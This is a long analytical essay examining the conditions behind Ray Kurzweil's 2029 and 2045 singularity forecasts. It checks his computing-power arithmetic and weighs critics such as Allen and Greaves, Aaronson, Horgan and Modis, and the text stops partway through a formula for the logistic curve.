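# The conditions Kurzweil's singularity forecast depends on, and whether they can all be met

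## What Kurzweil predicted and what it requires

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life beyond present understanding. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early text and speech recognition systems and now works at Google, expects artificial intelligence (AI) to reach the human level by 2029. He expects people to then merge with far more capable machines, and the merger to go far enough to count as a singularity around 2045. Kurzweil described this path in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates and wrote that the world was on schedule.

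### Three meanings of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. For example, 1/x has one at zero, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards that point. In physics, the word refers to the centre of a black hole, where density is in theory infinite. Kurzweil uses the term as a metaphor. He expects change to become too fast for people with today's intelligence to follow, but not infinitely fast.

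Kurzweil traces the historical use of "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to lead towards a singularity in human history. Later writers emphasised different things. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines that surpass people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, and so would build better ones. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, stressed that nobody living before the arrival of superhuman intelligence could say what would come after it, because the old rules would stop applying. Kurzweil uses the term to mean the merger of human thought with technology.

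An event could be a singularity in one of these senses but not another. An intelligence explosion might take place inside data centres while every human brain stayed as it was, which would fit Good's description but not Kurzweil's. Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge, at least in degree, about whether we can foresee what follows the singularity. He thinks this is difficult but not impossible, and he describes life afterwards in some detail. It is safest to use "singularity" for the general idea and "Kurzweil's trajectory" for the particular path he forecasts.

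### What should happen by 2029 and by 2045

Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date before either book, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, human judges exchange text messages on any subject with a machine and with human participants, without seeing which is which. The machine passes if the judges cannot pick it out after a certain time. Turing did not specify how to run the test, so a machine could pass an easy version. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on the outcome, for which they wrote stricter rules.

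Kurzweil points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, because judges would recognize a program that solved any mathematics problem instantly. He infers that AI able to pass the test will already exceed the best people in most fields.

Many researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Kurzweil's wording is sometimes broader. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his repeated forecast that in 2029 a machine will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". In 2005 he counted artistic aptitude, emotional response and physical movement through the world among human levels of ability. A text conversation cannot test physical movement, so a program could win him the bet in 2029 and still be unable to clear a table. Whether his forecast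 is judged correct will therefore depend on which wording is used.

During the 2030s, Kurzweil writes, people will connect the upper ranges of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The link would be a brain–computer interface, a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. It would rely largely on nanobots, hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller that could sense, compute and communicate inside the body. A Romanian news report on his views, Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, describes them as entering the brain through its capillaries. Kurzweil expects the machine part of a mind to offer thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the connection exists, and many millions of times by 2045.

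Kurzweil gives a different number for 2045 in each of the two books. He originally chose the year from a projection of computing power, and he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. The later figure, in the millions, describes how far people will have enlarged their own minds. The two figures measure different things, and neither has a test as definite as Turing's.

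### The six conditions

Chapter 1 of the 2005 book lists some three dozen statements, which Kurzweil calls "principles", about how the singularity will come about and what it will involve. Many describe consequences, such as nanobots that reverse pollution or intelligence that spreads through the universe. Six developments in the list make up the path to the singularity itself. Three of the six have no date in the list, and for two of those the table uses a date from a later chapter.

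| Condition | What Kurzweil expected in 2005 | His date | What needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hardware that can match the human brain | About 2010 for supercomputers, about 2020 for personal computers | Human-level AI |
| Brain understanding | A detailed grasp of how every region of the brain works | Within two decades, so about 2025 | Human-level AI, if it takes Kurzweil's route |
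| Human-level software | Effective software models of human intelligence, then a passed Turing test | Mid-2020s for the models, end of the 2020s for the test | Human-level AI |
| Self-improvement | Machines that redesign themselves in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow | No date; it follows human-level AI | Progress beyond the human level |
| Nanobots | Robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, built to molecular designs | No date in the list; the 2020s in chapter 4 | The merger |
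| Joining of brains to machines | Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries, until nonbiological thought predominates | No date in the list; predominance by the mid-2040s in chapter 3 | The merger |

As of October 2026, Kurzweil's dates for hardware, brain understanding and software models have passed. His date for the Turing test is three years away.

Kurzweil sees these six as parts of one acceleration. He attributes it to a law of accelerating returns, under which technologies advance faster and faster because each stage supplies the tools for the next. His critics, not Kurzweil, frame the six as conditions that must all hold.

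Kurzweil's own text partly supports this framing. He describes brain-scale hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" for human levels of ability. He says one of his principal assumptions is that nonbiological media can emulate the depth of human thinking. He also says that his whole story rests on our being able to understand our own intelligence. His projections explicitly do not rely on computing with subatomic particles or raising the speed of light, though he finds both worth discussing.

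The six developments do not all serve the same purpose. Human-level AI requires enough computing power and the right software. Understanding the brain matters because Kurzweil regards it as the best available blueprint for that software, though he grants that most AI research up to 2005 had used engineering methods that were not necessarily based on how the brain works. Self-improvement comes after human-level AI. Kurzweil argues that once machines can do an engineer's work, they can work on their own source code. Nanobots and the joining of brains to machines matter for the merger, but a machine could pass a Turing test without either.

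In 2005 Kurzweil also wanted to use nanobots as scanners, placed at millions or even billions of points inside living brains to record them at work. If human-level software required a full understanding of the brain, and that understanding required such scans, then human-level AI would have to wait for nanobots, just as the merger of humans and machines would.

The merger also depends on AI. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces that will expand the neocortex, so a delay in AI would probably delay the merger. In 2005 he placed the nanobots needed for brain scanning in the 2020s, and in 2024 he wrote of nanotechnology maturing in the 2030s. The middle of his timetable may therefore have already slipped by up to a decade, although the two passages concern somewhat different uses.

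### Understanding a brain and copying one

Kurzweil calls the brain understanding in the table reverse engineering, which means learning the brain's principles of operation well enough to reuse them in software. This falls well short of copying a person's brain. For this purpose, he writes, researchers need to scan the connections in a region only until they understand the basic pattern. A region may hold billions of neurons but only a limited number of neuron types, and he expects a model of the region to be simpler than a full model of its cells.

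A connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, is harder to produce. Whole brain emulation is harder still. It is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does, and people often call making one "uploading". Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed differ greatly between the two ends of this range. He thinks 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) is enough to reproduce what the brain does, but he allows 10¹⁹ cps, a thousand times as much, to reproduce all the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron. His 2029 forecast depends on the smaller figure.

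### The arithmetic behind the forecast

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Such growth is easy to overlook at first. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes away for a few weeks. By the time he returns, seven doublings have multiplied the pads by 128, and they cover the whole lake.

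In 2024 Kurzweil said that the price-performance of computing, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys, doubles about every sixteen months. The thousandfold gap between his two estimates for the brain is about ten doublings, which would take a little over thirteen years at that rate. Much of the forecast similarly turns a gap that looks enormous into a moderate number of years, provided that the doubling time stays the same.

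Moore's law is the best-known case of such growth. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, usually given as about every two years. This is an observed trend in one industry, not a law of physics. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reprints a review he wrote in 2005, the economist John Quiggin treats Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's argument that computers will first equal and then surpass human reasoning. Kurzweil himself gives it a smaller part, as one instance of a longer trend in price-performance that began before the transistor and will outlast it. The distinction matters because computation could keep getting cheaper by other means even if transistors stopped shrinking.

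The last piece of arithmetic concerns the six conditions taken together. Probability theorists call the joint occurrence of several events a conjunction, and a conjunction can never be more probable than the least probable event in it. For two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens. If Kurzweil's trajectory needs all six conditions, and one of them has a 10% chance of being met by 2045, then the trajectory has at most a 10% chance, however likely the other five conditions are.

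The rule gives only an upper limit on a claim's probability, and it applies only to the conditions that claim requires. Someone who gives nanobots a one in ten chance must give a merger through nanobots no more than that. They can still think human-level AI by 2029 is likely, as long as building it doesn't depend on nanobots scanning the brain first.

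## Kurzweil's case: one accelerating process drives every condition

Kurzweil thinks a single process, the law of accelerating returns, drives progress in faster computers, better brain scans, more capable software and smaller machines. This gives him a reason to reject treating the six conditions as independent. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all six would be only about a quarter.

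### How the law works

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA let living things record designs that worked, and later organisms built on that record. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were designing new ones on computers that worked out many of the details. Better tools tend to multiply a product's performance rather than add a fixed amount to it, so the gains compound.

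In Kurzweil's account, the process increases "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. A random string of digits contains a lot of information but no order. Order also differs from complexity, because the better solution is sometimes the simpler one. A shift in the thumb's pivot point made early hominids' bodies hardly any more complex, but it let them handle objects precisely enough to develop technology. Kurzweil concedes that order is hard to measure. Most of his evidence comes from information technologies, which have clear indexes such as calculations per second per dollar.

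He also offers a much longer timeline. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. The printing press took about a century to spread, while the mobile phone took only a few years. Kurzweil plotted the events that fifteen thinkers and reference works considered most important, and found that the gaps between them shrank exponentially. This is weaker evidence than price data, because people who compile such lists may divide the recent past more finely than the remote past, which would produce some apparent acceleration by itself.

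No single technology grows exponentially forever. Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and thinks each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Long-run exponential growth comes from a series of S-curves, each steeper and higher than the last. In the 1950s, for example, engineers got more computing for their money by shrinking vacuum tubes, until they could shrink them no further. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios, and computer makers switched to them. Kurzweil thinks such overlaps are typical. As a paradigm matures, research money flows towards a replacement, which is usually in use in some niche before the old method stalls.

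Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He plotted the price-performance of forty-nine machines from across the twentieth century and found that it kept improving through all five. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking before 2020, or a little later by Intel's estimate, and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over as the sixth paradigm. His model for this is the brain, where each connection between neurons performs only about two hundred calculations a second, but around a hundred trillion connections work at the same time. He considered several ways to build three-dimensional circuits, including carbon nanotubes, DNA, electron spin and light.

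Computing has therefore moved to a new underlying technology four times. That is a small sample, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a replacement will be ready when the old method reaches its limit.

The growth rate can also rise. As computing gets cheaper, people find more uses for it, the industry earns more, and more money goes into making computing cheaper still. Semiconductor revenue grew by 18% a year from 1958 to 2002 even though the price of a transistor collapsed. Kurzweil calls the result a second level of exponential growth. By his figures, price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005. His curve bends upwards on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line.

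The one-year figure is at the generous end of Kurzweil's own evidence. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, he explained that every two years twice as many transistors fit on a chip and each runs twice as fast, so the chip's power quadruples. But when he compared a computer he had used in 1967 with his 2004 notebook, the cost of a given processing speed had halved about every eighteen and a half months. He argues that the period would be shorter if gains in memory, storage and software were also counted.

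### Why a shared cause makes the chain less fragile

The law matters to the six conditions because Kurzweil applies it far beyond chips. He describes genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he includes human-level AI) as parts of one information revolution. In 2005 he reported that technology was shrinking by a factor of about four in each dimension every decade, a trend that points towards nanobots. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis of the 2005 book, reconstructs a similar argument about the brain: scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were doubling in size about as often, and working models followed soon after the data. Self-improvement is the same feedback loop, with machines doing the engineers' work.

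If Kurzweil is right, the conditions aren't independent. If cheap computing arrives on time, that is a reason to be more confident about brain scanning and AI, because researchers need computers to process the scans and to run AI. Progress on one condition can also speed up another, as when a model of a brain region suggests a new algorithm.

Each condition is also a broad goal that many groups pursue by different methods, so it can still be met if one project fails. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict from the laws of thermodynamics even though they can't predict the path of a single molecule. He thinks forecasters can likewise predict the overall capability that a given sum will buy, even though they can't tell which company or design will win.

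Kurzweil's best support for his claim that the pattern is wider than Moore's law comes from outside computer processors. The cost of reading one base pair of DNA fell from about ten dollars in 1990 to a couple of cents in 2004. Critics of the human genome project had calculated from its early speed that it would take thousands of years, yet he reports that it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Magnetic disks also improved exponentially, though their makers faced a different technical problem from chip designers and worked for different companies.

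They do not show that it covers all six conditions equally well. Geneticists knew what a finished sequence would look like, but nobody can list in advance everything that an understanding of the brain must include. Doubling the number of brain scans doubles the raw material, but understanding may grow more slowly. A shared cause also can't remove an obstacle that affects only one condition. If nanobots turned out to be unworkable inside a capillary, cheaper computing would not bring about the merger Kurzweil predicts. The shared cause is also a risk, because a general slowdown in computing would delay most of the conditions at once.

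### How Kurzweil calculated 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from comparing the computing capacity that people manufacture with the capacity of human brains. For the brain, Kurzweil scaled up from small parts that researchers had already imitated in software:

- Matching the image processing of a 0.02-gram piece of the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs some 75,000 times as much, which gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole.
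- The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the total again comes to around 10¹⁴.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, needed about 10⁸ cps. At the same cost per neuron, the whole brain would need about 10¹⁵.

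Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ cps to be cautious. His higher figure of 10¹⁹ is for copying a particular person's brain, and he reached it by counting connections instead. About 10¹⁴ connections, each able to act two hundred times a second, produce roughly 10¹⁶ events a second, and he allows a thousand calculations for each event. The lower estimates all assume that the unmodelled parts of the brain take about as much computation to imitate, for their size, as the parts researchers had modelled.

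Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ cps. Kurzweil then calculates how much new computing capacity the world will produce in a year by dividing annual spending by $1,000 and multiplying by the capacity $1,000 buys.

| Quantity | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Capacity produced in a year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
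| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Machines produced in a year, compared with all brains | About equal | About a billion times as much |

Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 because he expects machines to have a billionfold advantage over human brains by then, which he says would expand intelligence profoundly. He expects them only to equal human brains in the early 2030s, and he thinks that would not be enough.

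Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps is a factor of a billion, or about thirty doublings. For these to fit into the twelve to fifteen years between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, price-performance must double every five to six months. At the rate Kurzweil reported in 2005, one doubling a year, the thirty doublings would end in the early 2060s. His date therefore depends on the second level of exponential growth as well as the existing trend.

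His starting figure makes the climb look steeper than it otherwise would, but his other figures also imply more than one doubling a year. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he projects that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2025. Reaching 10²⁶ in 2045 would then take about thirty-three doublings in twenty years, or one every seven months. He also allows that specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise the early-2030s figure from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰, which would leave twenty doublings, at seven to nine months each.

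The forecast needs the doubling time to average five or six months between the early 2030s and 2045, and the past acceleration, if it continued, would not quite achieve that. By Kurzweil's account, the doubling time fell from two years to one in the second half of the twentieth century. If it halved again over the next fifty years, it would not reach six months until around 2050.

AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil wants to compare all machine intelligence with all human intelligence, but counts only the hardware that factories produce in one year. This makes little difference in practice, because if production doubles every year, all the computers ever made add up to at most twice the latest year's output.

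The choice of threshold matters more. AI Impacts cannot see why a billionfold advantage should mark the singularity when equality in the early 2030s does not, though it says the number might be an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. A threshold of a million would bring the date forward by about five years at the growth rate Kurzweil assumes, or by ten years at one doubling a year. Kurzweil gives no argument for choosing a billion over a million.

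AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil never compares the pace of software with the pace of hardware. His calculation of 2045 has no term for software. He argues separately that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow, and he does not show that this growth will keep up with the hardware. AI Impacts calls the gaps in the calculation "minor" and says the main disagreement between Kurzweil and his critics is over how fast this understanding grows. The gap concerning flow and stock does seem minor. The missing comparison with software is more serious, because without the right software 10³⁵ cps would only be a large amount of arithmetic.

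### His replies to Malthus, to software and to failure rates

Kurzweil replies to several objections he anticipated in chapter 9 of the 2005 book. One of them, the "criticism from Malthus", holds that exponential trends end when they exhaust their resources, as rabbits in Australia multiplied until the land could support no more. It is named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who warned that population would outgrow the food supply.

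Kurzweil agrees that computing has limits but puts them far beyond what his forecast requires. A kilogram of matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms, which he thinks could store about 10²⁷ bits. Each bit could change state at least 10¹⁵ times a second, so a kilogram could in principle perform 10⁴² calculations a second, 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains combined.

Heat need not rule out such a machine. Computers give off heat when they erase information, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that operations that lose no information can in principle avoid this. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only these reversible operations. A machine that worked this way would still need energy to deliver its answers and correct its errors, but far less than present computers use. Kurzweil proposes getting that energy from sunlight. He calculated that capturing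 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would meet the world's projected energy needs in 2030.

This is a good answer to the objection that physics forbids the forecast. It doesn't address the worry that progress will slow long before it reaches a physical limit, because factories become too expensive or the next paradigm is late. To answer that worry, Kurzweil relies on the four earlier changes of paradigm.

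The "criticism from software" is that hardware improves exponentially while programs do not. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, accused Kurzweil of assuming that the software would somehow appear. Kurzweil replies partly with examples. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of a speech recognition program fell from $5,000 to $50, its vocabulary grew from a thousand words to a hundred thousand, and it became able to handle continuous speech. Between 1945 and 1985, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to solve one standard kind of equation by a factor of 300,000, independently of any gains in hardware speed.

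Kurzweil admits that software improves more slowly and less predictably than hardware. He estimates from his own experience as a developer that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 between 2005 and 2029, while hardware that doubled every year would improve by a factor of about 17 million. He says his forecast does not rely on continued gains in software efficiency, because faster hardware can make up for their absence.

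Knowing what program to write is a separate problem from efficiency, and Kurzweil's "specific game plan" for it is to reverse engineer the brain. He thought the task manageable because the human genome, which specifies the brain's initial design, compresses to between thirty and a hundred million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. Much of the brain's later complexity comes from experience, which a machine could also acquire. But the size of a design is a poor guide to how long people will take to work it out, and his plan makes human-level software depend on reverse engineering the brain, the condition whose progress is hardest to measure.

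The "criticism from failure rates" is that computer systems break down catastrophically as they become more complex. Thomas Ray, a zoologist who works on evolutionary algorithms, wrote that engineers were reaching the limits of what they could design by conventional methods. Kurzweil answers that programs already handle many critical tasks with very few failures, and that any complex process is imperfect, including human intelligence. In a related reply to Lanier, he mentions software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care. These examples show that complex software can be dependable at a well-defined job, but human-level AI would have to handle jobs that nobody had defined beforehand.

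### What has changed since 2005

Kurzweil has kept his dates but changed some of the numbers behind them. The blogger polymath07 (2024), who compared the two books, reports that the 2024 one reduces the estimate of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ cps. The new figure is the lower end of his original range. A hundredfold reduction equals nearly seven doublings, so hardware should match a brain about seven years earlier at one doubling a year, or about nine years earlier at the sixteen-month rate he gave in 2024. Keeping the 2029 forecast makes sense if he expects the software to arrive after the computing power.

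Kurzweil's description of hardware growth has changed as well. In 2005 he described a line that curved upwards. Discussing his 2024 book on Science Friday, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said it had grown at the same exponential rate for 81 years. A straight line means there is no second level of exponential growth, which the original calculation of 2045 depends on. At sixteen months each, the thirty doublings from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps would take forty years and finish in the early 2070s.

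Kurzweil no longer describes 2045 in terms of that calculation. In an October 2025 lecture, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that people would have fully merged with AI by then and that their intelligence would expand "a millionfold". He still expects the connection in the 2030s, but he now describes the robots that would make it as the size of molecules rather than blood cells, the size given in his 2005 book.

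Kurzweil has become slightly bolder about when human-level AI will arrive, but he has not changed his forecast. He told Science Friday that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he saw no reason to revise his prediction. In a podcast interview that TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil* dates to 2026, he contrasted his forecast of AGI by 2029 with Elon Musk's forecast of 2026. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that systems in 2026 will "remind us of AGI" but will not yet convince people.

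He may also have raised the standard such a machine must meet. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, which reposts a summary of one of his talks, reports that he defined AGI as expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas across them. On this account, passing a Turing test shows only that a machine matches an ordinary person. The summary is second-hand, but the definition fits his older view that a machine able to pass the test would already outdo people in most fields.

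The 2024 book is also more specific about what AI still lacks. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, lists three shortcomings Kurzweil saw in the language models of the time: they lost track of earlier material, lacked common sense about the physical world, and missed social cues such as tone of voice. According to the blogger Wink's reading notes, Kurzweil considers AI's inability to develop its own software the most important gap to close for reaching the singularity. Wink also credits him with recognizing early that computing power was the important ingredient of intelligence, while his mentor Marvin Minsky put more faith in algorithms. If Kurzweil was right about computing power, progress in AI may depend less on reverse engineering the brain than his "game plan" of 2005 implied.

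The millionfold figure for 2045 is easier to reach than the old billionfold one, but it still constrains the timetable. A millionfold gain takes about twenty doublings, or just under twenty-seven years at sixteen months each. If the gain had to come from cheaper hardware alone, the computing that one person can afford would have had to equal one brain by about 2018. The Lifeboat Foundation's summary instead gives a thousandfold gain by 2045, which conflicts with what Kurzweil told his MIT audience and may be an error. A thousandfold gain would need only ten doublings, so affordable computing would not have to match a brain until about 2032.

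## The critics' case: one failed condition breaks the chain

Kurzweil's best-known critics focus on the software missing from his calculation of 2045. Most of them accept that computers will keep getting faster for some time. But they deny that faster computers will bring an understanding of the brain, or a program as capable as a brain, on the same timetable. If they are right about even one condition the forecast needs, progress on the others cannot make up for it.

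### Three routes to human-level software

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT's *Technology Review*. Allen was funding brain research. In a Forbes profile that Afflictor's *Understanding The Brain…* quotes, he compared the work to a medieval blacksmith's attempt to reverse engineer a jet plane. The blacksmith can't see how the wing attaches to the fuselage and doesn't know the theory of lift.

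Allen and Greaves begin with a point Kurzweil accepts, that hardware and software must both advance. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lays out the rest of their argument in steps. Human-level software could come from any of three sources, and they think each is unlikely by 2045:

- Researchers could gain a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves reply that science has barely begun to explain cognition and that its progress is irregular. Long spells of laboratory work lead to occasional insights that nobody can schedule, and a new theory sometimes forces researchers to reconsider what they thought they had settled.
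- Researchers could duplicate a brain by scanning it. Allen and Greaves answer with the example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.
- Engineers could build something equivalent from scratch. In 2011 AI research seemed to Allen and Greaves to be far from this, and they saw no sign that it was improving exponentially.

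Kurzweil needs only one of the three routes to human-level software to work, so Allen and Greaves must rule out all three. If each route had a one in five chance, the chance that at least one would succeed could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much their chances of success overlap. Showing that each route is unlikely to work therefore doesn't show that human-level software is unlikely. Allen and Greaves need a reason why all three would fail together, and they offer one.

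### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argue that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they typically need more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways, an effect they call the complexity brake. Each answer exposes harder questions. The brain is a severe case because evolution shaped each of its structures for a particular job. An engineer who understands one transistor on a chip understands the billions of identical ones beside it, but they say closer inspection of the brain keeps revealing more variation.

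A simple model shows how this could cancel out exponential progress in tools. Suppose that each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before, and that every two years better tools double the amount of work researchers can do. Researchers then reach one new level every two years, a constant pace, even though their tools improve exponentially. If each level takes four times as much work as the last, they need four years per level. If the multiplier itself keeps rising, each level takes longer than the one before.

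Allen and Greaves give no figures of this kind, and AI Impacts criticises them for it. Their evidence that progress is slow and much remains to be done is qualitative, so it can't show whether the work will still be unfinished by a particular year. Other experts disagree with them about the pace, and AI Impacts concludes that the question is open.

Economists have measured something similar in other fields. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, whose work Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises, found that research effort was rising substantially across a wide range of industries while research productivity fell sharply. Funk and Park, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, name semiconductors among the fields where productivity has declined. These findings support the idea that discoveries get harder to make. But the history of semiconductors also shows that a brake need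 not stop an exponential trend. Chips kept improving for decades, although each improvement took more research, because the industry increased its effort. Whether neuroscience can do the same depends on whether its tools and budgets grow fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty of its problems.

The complexity brake is also weaker on the third route, because an engineer who builds an intelligent machine from scratch can choose a simple design and need not copy the brain's details. Allen and Greaves say that the brake applies to AI research too, but their best evidence for it comes from biology.

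### What Kurzweil's reply settles

Kurzweil replied later that month in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011). He complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and had cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil had written the book to answer critics of his earlier work, who had already said that software was not progressing and that the brain was too complicated.

He also had two replies to the complexity brake itself. First, the brain repeats the same basic circuits many times, so researchers don't have to explain each one separately. Second, a model can leave out much of the biological detail. A pancreas contains a huge number of intricate cells, yet a model can reproduce how the organ regulates blood sugar without representing every organelle (the small working parts inside a cell).

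These replies deal well with the claim that every structure in the brain needs its own theory. They also show that a programmer doesn't necessarily need to know every biological detail. If engineers can leave out most of the detail, neuroscientists could keep discovering more without making the engineers' job harder.

The pancreas example works, however, because physiologists already know what a pancreas is for. They can check a model by seeing whether it releases the right amount of insulin. Nobody has a comparable description of what the brain regions behind language or planning compute, and finding one is much of the problem. Repetition helps only after someone has worked out what the repeated circuit does and how experience changes it. Kurzweil's reply makes the task smaller but doesn't include an estimate of how long the rest will take.

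Cannon (2011) argues in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that a singularity doesn't require understanding, because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. He is partly right, since a simulation of a whole brain could run without anyone knowing why it produces intelligent behaviour. But its programmers would still need to know how each kind of part responds to its inputs, which is the point of the bird example. Cannon is also describing whole brain emulation, whereas Kurzweil's plan is reverse engineering.

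### More data without more understanding

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a broader doubt in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post he wrote after reading Kurzweil's book. Aaronson agrees that many quantities Kurzweil charts have grown exponentially, but he doesn't think that growth is a basis for predicting when anyone will answer a hard question. He also points to fields, such as transport and energy, where progress seems to have slowed.

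Aaronson's main reason comes from his own field, theoretical computer science, where researchers can state some problems precisely and know what would count as a solution, yet have no idea how to find one. The most famous is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He doesn't work on that problem because researchers can't yet answer far easier questions that probably have to come first. He thinks human-level AI and an end to death are in the same position. He has learned to hedge when people ask how long such problems will take, because even the best mathematicians of the past couldn't judge how far they were from results that others eventually proved.

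Aaronson adds that the further away a goal is, the more likely researchers are to discover that it was the wrong goal. He doesn't claim to know what might make uploading a brain look misguided, but he thinks the lack of a known objection counts for less when the goal is distant. When pressed for a guess, he said human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for great surprises on the way.

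Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments that this guess does not follow. If fundamental breakthroughs are impossible to schedule, nobody knows that they are far away either. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. His objection is sound, because Aaronson's argument counts equally against a forecast of centuries and one as exact as 2045. It supports a wide range of dates, some of them early.

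The science journalist John Horgan makes the case from biology in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), an essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, and later in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He argues that research in neuroscience and genetics has mainly uncovered deeper levels of complexity, which have frustrated attempts to turn the findings into treatments. He cites press reports from around 2010 that, ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had seen little of the benefit politicians had promised, and geneticists were "almost back to square one" in searching for the roots of common diseases. Targeted cancer drugs and treatments for Alzheimer's disease had also failed in a series of trials.

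Horgan's use of genetics is effective because the genome project is one of Kurzweil's favourite examples. The sequencing finished on time, but understanding of disease lagged behind, and understanding of the brain could lag behind brain scanning in the same way.

Horgan's examples are weaker evidence about AI. Curing a disease requires changing a living body safely, which scientists may be unable to do even when they understand the mechanism well, whereas a programmer borrowing an idea from the brain needs only the idea. Ten disappointing years are also a short record for judging a forecast that runs to 2045, so Horgan gives a reason to expect slow progress in brain science but doesn't show that it will stop.

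### Disputes over the trend data

Other critics doubt that the history of technology shows the acceleration Kurzweil sees in it. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled the lists of historical milestones that Kurzweil used. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the fifteen sources behind Kurzweil's chart were not all independent. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Another came to him without dates, so he filled them in himself. A third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added the fifteenth, which was an average of thirteen of the others.

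A deeper problem is that hindsight favours recent events when people choose milestones. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. Modis grants that this bias could account for all of the apparent acceleration.

Modis also objects to the way Kurzweil fits curves. Kurzweil reports a high correlation between his exponential curves and the data, but a curve can correlate highly with data and still fit it badly. For example, a steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly, although either would describe the other very poorly. When Modis fitted curves to US economic output using a stricter measure of error, a curve that levels off did about three times better than an exponential.

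That curve is the logistic, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve. Growth on it is proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

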